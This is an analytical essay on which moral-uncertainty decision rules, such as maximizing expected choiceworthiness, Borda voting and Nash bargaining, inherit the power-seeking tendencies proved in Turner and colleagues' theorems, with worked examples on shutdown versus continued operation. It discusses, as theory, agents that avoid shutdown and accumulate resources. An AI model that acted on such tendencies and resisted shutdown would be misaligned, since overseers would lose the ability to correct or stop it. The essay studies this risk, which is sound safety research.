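# Which moral-uncertainty decision rules inherit power-seeking tendencies

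## What is moral uncertainty, and what does it mean to tend to seek power?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one morally ought to do that remains even when one knows all the relevant facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on eating out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the nets would do and still not know whether she has to buy them, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

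In research on artificial agents, an agent seeks power, roughly, when it acts to stay in operation and keep many possible futures within its reach. Alexander Turner and several co-authors have proved that a broad class of decision procedures tends to do this. Philosophers have proposed several rules for acting under moral uncertainty. These rules are also decision procedures, so we can ask which of them belong to Turner's class.

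### Theories, credences and choiceworthiness

Descriptions of a decision under moral uncertainty usually start with a set of options and a set of moral theories. A theory can be a complete system, such as utilitarianism, or a narrow view, such as one on whether killing is worse than letting die. The agent has a credence in each theory, which is the probability it gives to the theory being true. Each theory assigns each option a choiceworthiness, which represents the strength of the reasons for choosing that option if the theory is true. If each option leads with certainty to one outcome, these values can be assigned to the outcomes instead. A profile consists of all the theories' values and the agent's credences.

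Some moral theories only rank options by choiceworthiness, from best to worst. Others also specify how large the gaps are, so that one option can be slightly better than a second and much better than a third. In these theories, choiceworthiness can be expressed in numbers, but the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for degrees of temperature.

That freedom causes trouble as soon as there are two theories. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose a drug gives nine more years to someone who has lived sixteen. A utilitarian who counts years puts the gain at 25 − 16 = 9. A prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its years puts it at 5 − 4 = 1, which suggests that one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If the drug instead goes to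 someone who has lived sixty-four years, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain falls to about 0.54, and the exchange rate becomes about 16.5 (their book rounds the smaller gain to 0.5 first and gets 18). Neither theory seems to determine which rate is right.

Some choices under moral uncertainty hardly need a special decision rule. Jane would enjoy the foie gras and the vegetarian risotto equally, and she thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better on one view and worse on none, so it seems clear that she should order it. The choice is harder when each option is bad on some theory. In another of the book's examples, a doctor, Susan, is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. Option A is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Option C is the reverse. Option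 B is slightly wrong either way. MacAskill and colleagues think that Susan should choose B, because A and C both risk a grave wrong. But B is wrong according to every theory in which she has any credence, so she can't reach it by following a single theory and needs a rule that considers how all of them evaluate each option.

Not everyone accepts that there is a right way to act under moral uncertainty. Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman have argued that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth, whatever the person believes about it. This dispute matters less for the question of power than one might expect, because an agent that acts on its credences in several moral theories is following some rule, good or bad, and we can ask what that rule makes it do.

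### The rules

Under my favorite theory (MFT), an agent follows the moral theory in which it has the highest credence. Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), it chooses the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by its credence in each.

Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, compare MFT and MEC using a choice about eating meat. The meal is worth 10 to the eater and costs the animal 100. The agent has credence 0.2 in a theory that counts animals, on which eating is worth −90, and credence 0.8 in a theory that ignores them, on which eating is worth 10. Abstaining is worth 0 on both. Under MFT, the agent follows the second theory because it has the higher credence, and so eats. Under MEC, the agent abstains because eating has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = −10, which is less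 than 0.

The example shows that MFT ignores how much is at stake according to the other theories, which is the most common objection to it. MacAskill and colleagues raise a different objection. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival, then notices that "utilitarianism" covers two slightly different theories, each of which deserves 0.3. The rival is now the favorite theory, so MFT's recommendation can change even though the agent has learned nothing relevant to the choice.

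They defend MEC largely by analogy with uncertainty about ordinary facts. Someone who is unsure whether it is wrong to eat chicken may not know whether she is unsure about what the bird experiences or about how much those experiences matter morally, and it would be odd if the right decision depended on which it was. The analogy also means that MEC shares the drawbacks of expected value. For example, *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) discusses how a theory with a tiny credence can dominate the decision if its stakes are large enough. MEC also needs a common scale for all the theories, and the drug example suggests that there isn't always one.

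Variance normalization addresses the missing scale by rescaling the theories so that each one's values have the same variance over a chosen set of options, then averaging as MEC does. In practice, one subtracts a theory's mean value from each of its values and divides the result by the standard deviation. This is meant to make each theory's influence proportional to its credence, regardless of how large its numbers are.

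If the theories only rank options, there is nothing to average, and one can turn to voting. Under Borda voting, each theory gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower and takes away a point for every option it ranks higher. The option with the highest credence-weighted total wins. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, a judge who believes a defendant innocent faces a crowd that will riot if she acquits him, and she divides her credence among three theories:

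| Credence | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 0.35 | Convict, retry, acquit |
| 0.34 | Retry, acquit, convict |
| 0.31 | Acquit, retry, convict |

Under MFT, the choice is to convict an innocent man, because the theory with the highest credence, 35%, favors conviction. The Borda totals are −0.60 for convicting, 0.68 for a retrial and −0.08 for acquittal, so Borda voting selects the retrial, which no theory ranks last.

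The remaining rules treat the theories as parties that negotiate with one another. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the agent does what the parliament would decide. The version they favor uses proportional-chances voting, in which a lottery selects the winner and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Because every vote raises an option's chance of winning, even delegates of theories with low credence have something to trade.

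Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and model the decision as a negotiation between parts of the agent, each committed to a different theory. Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the option that maximizes the product of the theories' gains over what they would get if talks failed, with each gain raised to the power of the credence. In symbols, it maximizes

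(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

where uᵢ is the option's value on theory i, pᵢ is the credence in that theory, and dᵢ is what the theory receives if bargaining fails. The d's together make up the disagreement point. The formula leaves open what that point should be, and somebody has to choose it.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner uses "power" more broadly than ordinary speech, where it often means power over other people. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, introduced Turner's research in 2021 as the study of AI agents through "the range of goals they can achieve", which is a fair description of power in this sense. Money and being alive are both forms of power, since they help with most things a person might want.

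Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man stands at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him and the game is over. If he goes right, he survives and can end up at either an apple or a cherry. That makes one outcome after death and two after survival. Now give the three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 and let Pac-Man head for the one worth most. There are six ways to hand out the values:

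| Death | Apple | Cherry | Pac-Man's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survival |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survival |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survival |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survival |

Four of the six assignments favor survival, and this count doesn't depend on the particular values. In either assignment that makes death best, swapping death's value with the apple's or the cherry's makes survival best. Each assignment that favors death therefore has two partners that favor survival, and no two assignments share a partner.

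None of the four assignments assigns value to survival itself. Pac-Man goes right because the outcome he wants is there, and more outcomes lie to the right than to the left. This is also why keeping options open counts as seeking power. Averaged over the six assignments, the best Pac-Man can get after going left is worth 5, because death is the only outcome. After going right it is worth about 8.3, because he can pick whichever fruit has the higher value. An agent at the apple-and-cherry end of the maze is better placed to achieve an unspecified goal, so an agent that moves there gains power whether or not it cares about power.

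"Tend" describes how a procedure behaves across the settings one could give it, not an urge inside any one agent. It is also not a forecast, because a designer who always chose one of the first two rows would get a Pac-Man who always dies. Some procedures don't have the tendency at all, such as one that walks into the ghost whatever values it receives.

Turner and Tadepalli show that an agent need not maximize anything to behave as in the Pac-Man example. Many procedures that are far from optimal also favor the larger set of outcomes under most of their settings. This makes the example relevant to moral uncertainty, because voting and bargaining rules don't simply maximize one theory's values.

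### Where the two ideas meet

The worry behind this work is that an advanced AI system could do great damage by protecting its own existence and competing with people for control. If most goals reward such behavior, good intentions in choosing the goal may not be enough to prevent it. Instead of one fixed goal, a system could have credences in many moral theories and a rule for combining them.

One might hope that such an agent would be less drawn to power. An agent that hedges, as Susan does, steers away from options that are extremely wrong according to a theory in which it has decent credence, and these could well include resisting shutdown or taking control from people. Hedging also gives it a reason to accept second-best outcomes that an agent with a single goal would pass over, which might include being switched off.

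Combining moral theories might instead strengthen an agent's tendency to seek power, because resources are useful under most of them. A utilitarian can turn money into welfare, an egalitarian can redistribute it, and even a morality made up mainly of prohibitions usually includes some duties that an agent has to exist to carry out. If nearly every theory gives the agent a reason to stay in operation, uncertainty about which theory is true would not weaken the tendency to seek power.

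Neither argument gets very far without saying which rule the agent uses, and no published work seems to have taken the rules through Turner's theorems one at a time. Most of the answer has to come from short derivations that start from the published definitions. A small invented example, the compromise case, helps to keep them concrete. An agent can accept shutdown, or it can keep running and then bring about one of two outcomes, b1 or b2. It has credence in two theories:

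| Theory | Credence | Shutdown | b1 | b2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory 1 | 0.51 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 0.49 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

This example assumes that the values are on a common scale. As in the Pac-Man example, shutdown leads to one outcome and carrying on leads to two. The conflict is similar to the one in Susan's case, since the best outcome according to each theory is the worst according to the other, and shutdown is a decent second choice according to both.

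The rules don't all choose the same option in this profile, but a single profile can't reveal a tendency. Testing for one requires moving the columns around, so that b1 or b2 sometimes gets the pair of sixes and shutdown gets a ten and a zero, and checking how often the rule still chooses shutdown.

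## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and must the agent be optimal?

The theorems use the same kind of counting as the Pac-Man table. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the first of them for agents that always follow the best available policy. Turner and Tadepalli then showed that the argument mostly holds without that assumption.

### States, rewards and options

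The first theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning. Such a process has finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent takes an action, which along with the current state determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, the reward the agent receives at each step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. A policy specifies an action for each state.

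Turner and colleagues hold the states and transitions fixed and study which policies are optimal across many reward functions. Their main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state. It can't leave any of these once it enters. Each room has an entrance state, which the agent passes through once, and two inner states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either inner state, R1 or R2, indefinitely or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in L1, but from L2 it must return immediately to L1.

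An option here is a whole course of future behavior. Turner and colleagues describe it by its visit distribution, the number of times the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. Take an agent at L1 with γ = 0.9. If it stays, it makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to L1. If it alternates between L1 and L2, it makes about 5.26 to L1 and 4.74 to L2. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of discounted visits times reward.

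Alternating between R1 and R2 is never strictly better than staying in whichever gives more reward, so this option is "dominated" and can be ignored in most of the theorems. Alternating between L1 and L2, however, can be strictly best, because the agent cannot stay in L2.

### POWER

The formal measure of power is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't do anything about that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

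Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has POWER 1/2, the average of a single draw. R1 has POWER 2/3, because from there the agent can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. L1 has POWER (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. This is between the values for Shutdown and R1 because an agent that prefers L2 can occupy it only every other step.

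These figures depend on the distribution. If we are certain that the agent gets a reward only for being shut down, no state has more POWER than shutdown. A claim that agents "tend" to seek power therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on choosing a convenient distribution.

Turner and colleagues define "most" using orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of functions produced by reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way, like the six assignments in the Pac-Man example. The orbit of a distribution over reward functions is the set of distributions produced by applying each reassignment to the whole distribution. One quantity is at least as large as another for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, it is strictly larger for at least as many members as it is strictly smaller for.

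The relation has to hold in each orbit separately, so a result can't come from one favorable family of reward functions. But it is weaker than the word "most" suggests, because ties aren't counted and an even split is enough. It also compares only two things at a time. If R1 beats L1 in most members of an orbit and L1 beats shutdown in most members, it doesn't follow that most members rank all three in that order, because the two majorities may not contain the same members.

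### Why going right beats going left

One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping certain pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. In the example, we swap the two entrances with each other, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2. Every option on the left then becomes an option on the right. The reverse fails because staying in R2 would become staying in L2, which the agent can't do.

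Proposition 6.6 applies this to POWER. If the options at one state contain a copy of the undominated options at another, then the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions, at every discount rate. If the first state also has an undominated option outside the copy, the relation doesn't hold in the other direction, at least for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

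Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, where the options after a contain a copy of the options after a′. If a′ doesn't lead back to the present state, a tends to seek more POWER than a′. If the agent can reach the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of them, a tends to be optimal at least as often as a′. Going right and going left satisfy both conditions.

The proof idea is short. Suppose that going left is strictly better under some reward function, and swap the rewards of the two rooms. The agent can now do at least as well on the right as it could on the left before, because the right-hand room contains a copy of the left. On the left, it can do no better than it could on the right before. So

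right after ≥ left before > right before ≥ left after

and going right is now strictly better. Swapping a second time restores the original rewards, so two left-favoring reward functions can't turn into the same right-favoring one. Going right therefore never loses the count in any orbit, and in some orbits it wins outright. If L2 and R2 each pay 1 and everything else pays 0, the swap changes nothing, and right is still better because the agent can stay in R2 and collect its reward at every step.

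### Shutdown and the patient agent

Proposition 6.9 doesn't show that going left tends to be optimal over shutting down at every discount rate, because neither room contains a copy of shutdown. An agent that shuts down reaches its permanent state in one step, whereas an agent that enters a room has to pass through the entrance first. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) nevertheless makes this claim when describing the example, alongside the claim that going right tends to be optimal over going left at every discount rate.

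A small count, which is in neither paper, shows the gap. Suppose six of the eight states give a reward of 1 and the other two give 0. In each of the 28 ways to place the zeros, at least one of the three first moves lets the agent receive 1 at every later step. For an agent that discounts the future, a move is therefore optimal exactly when it allows this. Shutting down is optimal unless the shutdown state gives 0. Going right is optimal unless its entrance or both of its inner states give 0. Going left is optimal unless its entrance or L1 gives 0.

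| First move | Optimal placements, discounted reward | Optimal placements, average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down | 21 | 21 |
| Go left | 15 | 21 |
| Go right | 20 | 27 |
| Go left or right | 26 | 28 |

At any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal slightly more often than going right and much more often than going left. The last column is for an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. The entrance doesn't matter to this agent because one step makes no difference to the average, so going right is optimal most often.

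Turner and colleagues state their shutdown result for patient agents, which maximize average reward. They use long-run patterns instead of visit distributions. Each pattern gives the share of time an agent eventually spends in each state. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of patterns. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and no other undominated pattern shares a state with either set, then such an agent tends to end up following a pattern in the larger set.

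Corollary 6.14 is a special case for states in which the agent can stay forever. If there are at least two such states, the agent tends not to end up in any particular one of them, and if there are at least three, the reverse tendency can't also hold. Ending up in a state means staying there for good, so a robot may cross the middle of a room many times and still tend not to end up there. An agent that enters shutdown can't leave, so Turner and colleagues conclude that agents with the highest average reward tend to avoid shutdown altogether. They also conjecture that sufficiently patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

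These results are not true by definition, even though POWER measures what an optimal agent can attain. In another small environment, again with uniform random rewards, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. This is possible because POWER depends on how much an agent can get on average, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is the best one. We need to know what rules for moral uncertainty choose in order to compare them, so the results about choice are more useful here than those about POWER.

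### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that power-seeking theorems make fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals, above all that it maximizes a discounted sum of the rewards it receives at each step. His own version uses decision trees and lets the agent value final outcomes in any way, although the agent must still maximize expected utility. He counts Turner and Tadepalli's work among the theorems restricted to discounted rewards, but their most general results cover outcomes of any sort, including whole histories, and don't require the agent to maximize anything.

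The theorems concern two sets of outcomes, A and B, and a decision procedure with a parameter θ. The parameter is often a utility function, but it can be anything with permutable parts. We say that θ favors A if it makes the procedure more likely to choose an outcome in A than one in B, and vice versa.

A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B (definition 3.3) if a single permutation turns every A-favoring parameter into a B-favoring one. For a utility-maximizing Pac-Man, swapping death's value with the apple's does this. By the same pairing argument as before, each orbit then contains at least as many B-favoring parameters as A-favoring ones.

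Multiple retargetability (definition 3.5) gives a stronger result. For each orbit, one must be able to find n permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each of them turns every A-favoring member of the orbit into a B-favoring one.
- The new parameters are ones that the procedure accepts.
- Two different permutations never produce the same new parameter, even from different starting points.

By Theorem 3.6, every orbit then has at least n times as many members that favor B as members that favor A. To see why, suppose k members of an orbit favor A. The first permutation maps them to k distinct members that favor B, because a permutation never sends two parameters to the same place. The second permutation gives k more, all new by the last condition. After n permutations, there are at least n × k members that favor B.

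This also bounds the proportions. If b members favor B, then b ≥ n × a, so a + b ≥ (n + 1) × a, and the members that favor A make up at most 1/(n + 1) of the orbit. At least n/(n + 1) of the orbit therefore favors B or is tied. For Pac-Man, n is 2, so the bound is 2/3, which matches the four out of six assignments in the table.

The result requires that the permutations never collide, meaning that no two death-favoring parameters share a survival-favoring partner. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial procedure for the three Pac-Man outcomes that violates this condition. Every death-favoring parameter still has two survival-favoring partners, as in the original example, but the parameters share these partners, so three parameters in the orbit favor death and three favor survival.

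In practice, one finds suitable permutations by looking for copies of A in B. B contains n copies of A if there are n swaps that each move A onto a part of B without moving the parts used by the other swaps. The two fruits, for example, contain two copies of death. If A has two outcomes and B has five, B contains two copies of A, so at least two-thirds of each orbit weakly favors B. The true share can be higher. A maximizer that values all seven outcomes differently chooses from B in 5/7 of the orbit. If staying alive leads to 500 times as many outcomes as dying, at least 500/501 of each orbit weakly favors staying alive.

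### Procedures that don't maximize

In proposition A.11, Turner and Tadepalli prove that the n-to-1 ratio holds for several ways of choosing among a finite set of options, whenever B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged:

- Optimal choice takes an option with the highest expected utility, whether or not it breaks ties at random.
- Anti-optimal choice takes an option with the lowest expected utility.
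- Boltzmann choice picks at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with expected utility.
- Best-of-k choice draws k options at random and takes the best of them.
- Satisficing picks at random among all options that reach some threshold.
- Quantilizing picks at random from a top fraction of the options, such as the best tenth.

Three of these procedures behave as follows on the Pac-Man values, when the satisficer accepts anything worth at least 3 and the Boltzmann chooser has a temperature of 1 (a higher temperature would make its choices more random):

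| Death | Apple | Cherry | Minimizer's choice | Boltzmann chance of survival | Satisficer's chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Survival | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Survival | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survival | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Death | 1.000 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survival | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Death | 1.000 | 1 |

The minimizer and the maximizer each survive in four of the six assignments, though not the same four. Death is the worst outcome in only two of the six, so in the other four a Pac-Man that seeks the worst outcome has to stay alive to reach it.

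The satisficer, which is content with a "good enough" outcome, has a milder tendency. It strictly favors survival in two of the six assignments and is indifferent in the other four. (The original table's caption gives the strict share as two-thirds for every procedure, but the satisficer's entries give one-third.) The satisficer often accepts death, but death is not more likely than survival under any assignment.

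Theorem A.13 explains why such different procedures behave alike. It covers every procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the number of options and their expected utilities. Whether an option is death or the apple affects such a procedure's choice only through that option's expected utility.

Suppose that some procedure of this kind is more likely to choose death than survival, and swap the values of death and the apple. The list of values is the same as before, so the apple now has the probability that death had, and death has the probability that the apple had. Survival includes the apple, so it is always at least as probable as the apple alone. Hence

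survival after ≥ apple after = death before > survival before ≥ apple before = death after

and survival is now more likely than death. The same steps work for the cherry, which supplies the second permutation. Nothing in the argument depends on whether the procedure tends to choose high values, low values or middling ones.

The requirement that swaps leave the set of options unchanged excludes some swaps. Suppose Pac-Man could also choose a coin flip between death and the cherry, but not one between the apple and the cherry. Swapping death with the apple would turn an available gamble into an unavailable one, so that swap would no longer count. Swapping death with the cherry would still count, but the guaranteed ratio would be one instead of two.

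### Where the theorems stop

Turner and Tadepalli use the name "stubborn" for the procedure that always walks into the ghost. It chooses death whatever the outcomes are worth, so permuting the parameter never changes its choice. It therefore isn't retargetable, and Theorem A.13 doesn't apply. But ignoring the parameter isn't enough to exempt a procedure. A Pac-Man who picks one of the three outcomes at random also ignores his utility function, and he survives with probability 2/3 under every assignment.

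A procedure can also fail to be retargetable because it isn't capable enough. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. Agents trained with DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never get out of the first room, however the items are rewarded. They then consider a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms. If it trains an agent to stay behind with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword farther on, so swapping the two rewards makes the agent fetch the sword instead. So an agent doesn't have to be optimal to have the tendency, but it must be competent enough for a change in its goal to change where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

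Turner and colleagues assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely, and they note that real tasks are rarely like this and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Theorem 3.6 doesn't assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli don't see how to apply it when there are infinitely many states and the agent observes them only partly. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that counting the members of an orbit doesn't account for designers usually trying to choose good reward functions.

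Turner and Tadepalli add that their results give no cause for alarm if a system has the right goals. For example, people would want a mapmaking robot with good aims to keep itself running. Turner and Tadepalli are also less concerned about procedures that are retargetable only over single actions, not over final outcomes. Their results don't apply to procedures that aren't retargetable at all.

One cannot always tell from theorem A.13 whether a rule for moral uncertainty falls under that last exemption. The theorem takes one utility function as its input, whereas a profile has a separate set of values and a credence for each moral theory. The definition of retargetability is more general, since it allows any parameter that one can permute, including a profile.

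## If most theories favor keeping power, will an agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness keep it?

Not necessarily, because MEC doesn't count how many theories favor an option. It replaces the whole profile with one utility function, the credence-weighted average of the theories' values, and acts on that function alone. In symbols, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = p₁ × u₁(A) + p₂ × u₂(A) + …

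where uᵢ(A) is the option's choiceworthiness on theory i and pᵢ is the credence in that theory. In the compromise case, this gives:

| | Shutdown | b1 | b2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory 1 (credence 0.51) | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Theory 2 (credence 0.49) | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

Both theories rank a survival outcome first, yet MEC chooses shutdown.

### Where the inference goes wrong

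Each theory gives the agent a reason to keep running, but for a different purpose. The agent can bring about only one of b1 and b2, so survival is worth 5.1, the average for the better of the two. Crediting each theory with its own best outcome would overstate this value as 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 10 = 10. MEC averages the theories' valuations of each outcome and then takes the highest average, which can never be larger than the average of the theories' separate maximums and is often much smaller.

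POWER is also an average of maximums, which makes sense for an agent that knows its own reward function when it acts. An MEC agent that is still unsure between the two theories when it chooses between b1 and b2 can't get 10 on both. (If it expected to learn the answer first, survival would be worth more to it.)

The inference does hold if a single lottery over the survival options beats shutdown on every theory. Suppose shutdown were worth only 4 on each theory. A fair coin flip between b1 and b2 is worth 5 on both, so its average is 5 whatever the credences are. The better of b1 and b2 has an average at least as high as the coin flip's, so MEC would choose survival at any credences. When shutdown is worth 6, no coin, however biased, beats it on both theories, because b1 and b2 would each need a chance above 0.6.

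The same holds for any finite number of theories and outcomes. If some mixture of survival outcomes is better than shutdown on every theory, MEC never chooses shutdown. If every mixture is worse than shutdown on at least one theory, MEC chooses shutdown at some credences, by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

This helps explain why the argument from useful resources sounds convincing. An agent can often divide money between a utilitarian project and an egalitarian one. Suppose we add a third survival outcome, b3, in which the agent splits its resources and scores 7 on both theories. The average of b3 is 7, so MEC now chooses to keep running. The choice therefore depends on whether the agent can use its power in a way that is good enough on all the theories at once.

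Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power will better predict what artificial agents do if they have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Something similar seems plausible for MEC, since an agent with vast resources is more likely to have an outcome like b3 available.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that moral uncertainty leads to power-seeking could mean any of the following:

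- There is a tendency: most relabelings of the agent's profile make its rule choose survival.
- There is agreement: most of the agent's credence is in theories whose best outcome requires survival.
- The agent makes that choice: its rule selects survival at the credences and values it actually has.

The theorems are about the tendency. To see how it relates to the other two claims, we relabel the outcomes of the compromise case in all six ways, moving both theories' values together and keeping the credences fixed. Each pair in the table gives an outcome's value on theory 1, then on theory 2.

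| Shutdown | b1 | b2 | Averages, in the same order | Credence in theories that rank survival first | MEC's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 6 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 6, 5.1, 4.9 | 1.00 | Shutdown |
| 6, 6 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 6, 4.9, 5.1 | 1.00 | Shutdown |
| 10, 0 | 6, 6 | 0, 10 | 5.1, 6, 4.9 | 0.49 | b1 |
| 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 6, 6 | 5.1, 4.9, 6 | 0.49 | b2 |
| 0, 10 | 6, 6 | 10, 0 | 4.9, 6, 5.1 | 0.51 | b1 |
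| 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 6, 6 | 4.9, 5.1, 6 | 0.51 | b2 |

MEC tends to favor survival, choosing it in four of the six rows. But it chooses shutdown in the two rows where both theories rank a survival outcome first. In the two rows with a credence of 0.49, it chooses survival even though most of the agent's credence is in a theory that ranks shutdown first. MEC always chooses the compromise outcome, worth 6 on both theories, because it has the highest average. Two of the three outcomes that can be the compromise are survival outcomes.

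Even if every theory favors keeping power and an agent using MEC keeps it, that doesn't imply a general tendency to do so. Suppose the agent can shut down immediately, shut down after saving its work, or keep running, and every theory ranks keeping running first. The agent then keeps running. But two of the three outcomes involve shutdown, so most relabelings of this profile lead to shutdown.

The agent's choice depends on its credences as well as the theories' values. In the original compromise case, MEC chooses shutdown as long as the credence in theory 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.65, b1 has an average of 6.5 and MEC chooses survival. The choice changes even though the theories agree just as much as before and survival still wins in four of the six relabelings.

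The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar inference in stating the instrumental convergence thesis. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as power because these would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Thorstad objects that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

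His point carries over to MEC, since an agent with credence in several theories has to consider the downsides of each course of action under all of them. But unlike the bank robbery, survival in the compromise case isn't bad in itself under either theory. Shutdown ranks highest only because the theories differ on what the agent should do if it survives.

### How the theorems apply to MEC

Turner and colleagues state their results for probability distributions over reward functions, which represent an observer's uncertainty about which reward function the agent will optimize. An agent's own credences in several theories shouldn't be used in the theorems this way, even though they look like such a distribution. In the compromise case, using them would give a 100% probability that survival is optimal, which only repeats that the theories agree. That figure would be right for an agent that draws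 one theory at random, in proportion to its credences, and then follows it, but an MEC agent doesn't choose this way.

A better argument starts from Turner and colleagues' remark that their results don't depend on anyone being uncertain about the reward function. The results also hold for distributions that put all their probability on a single reward function, and therefore for individual reward functions, including the average that MEC uses.

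Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, apply the same reduction to training agents that act under moral uncertainty. They note that ordinary reinforcement learning is enough for MEC if the theories share a scale. At each step, the agent's reward is the sum of the choiceworthiness that each theory assigns to its action, weighted by the credence in that theory. The credences are fixed, and might come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. The agent then learns from this combined reward in the same way as an agent with a single goal.

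Ecoffet and Lehman's setup is slightly more general than the one in the first power-seeking theorems, where Turner and colleagues use rewards that depend only on the state. Ecoffet and Lehman also let choiceworthiness depend on the action and let each theory have its own discount rate, although they don't discount in their short experiments. If two theories have different discount rates, the weighted sum of their values generally isn't a discounted sum of rewards at any one rate, so the results for Markov decision processes don't cover it. We can still treat each complete history as an outcome, average the theories' values for it, and use theorem A.13.

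If we use the average as the utility function, MEC meets that theorem's condition, because its choices then depend only on the options' expected utilities. So the n-to-1 ratio that Turner and Tadepalli prove for such procedures holds in every orbit of the average, under the same conditions on copies and swaps. In the compromise case, n is 2 and the ratio is exactly four to two.

This result is about relabelings of the average, while the question was about relabelings of the profile. For MEC the two give the same proportions. The average for each outcome depends only on the theories' values for that outcome, so relabeling the profile and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then relabeling. Several relabeled profiles can have the same average. At credences of 0.5, for example, b1 and b2 both average 5, so the six profiles give only three different averages. Survival wins for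 two of the three, so the proportion is still two-thirds.

An agent that only approximates MEC also has this tendency. For example, if it chooses options with Boltzmann probabilities, using the average as its utility function and a temperature of 1, it chooses shutdown with a probability of about 0.57 in the original compromise case. In the four relabelings that put the compromise on a survival outcome, it chooses survival with a probability of at least 0.76.

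### What the theories have to be like

All of this assumes that the theories measure value on a common scale, that risky options are ranked by their expected value, and that the theories assign value to outcomes.

The main argument for MEC is the analogy with uncertainty about ordinary facts. MacAskill and colleagues defend this analogy against the objection that a moral theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so it makes no sense to speak of its chances. They point out that the same holds for the claim that the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. The main objection to MEC comes from its need for a common scale. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, takes seriously the worry that any such scale would be arbitrary, but argues that agents should sometimes hedge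 between theories anyway, and that the theories' content can often guide the comparison.

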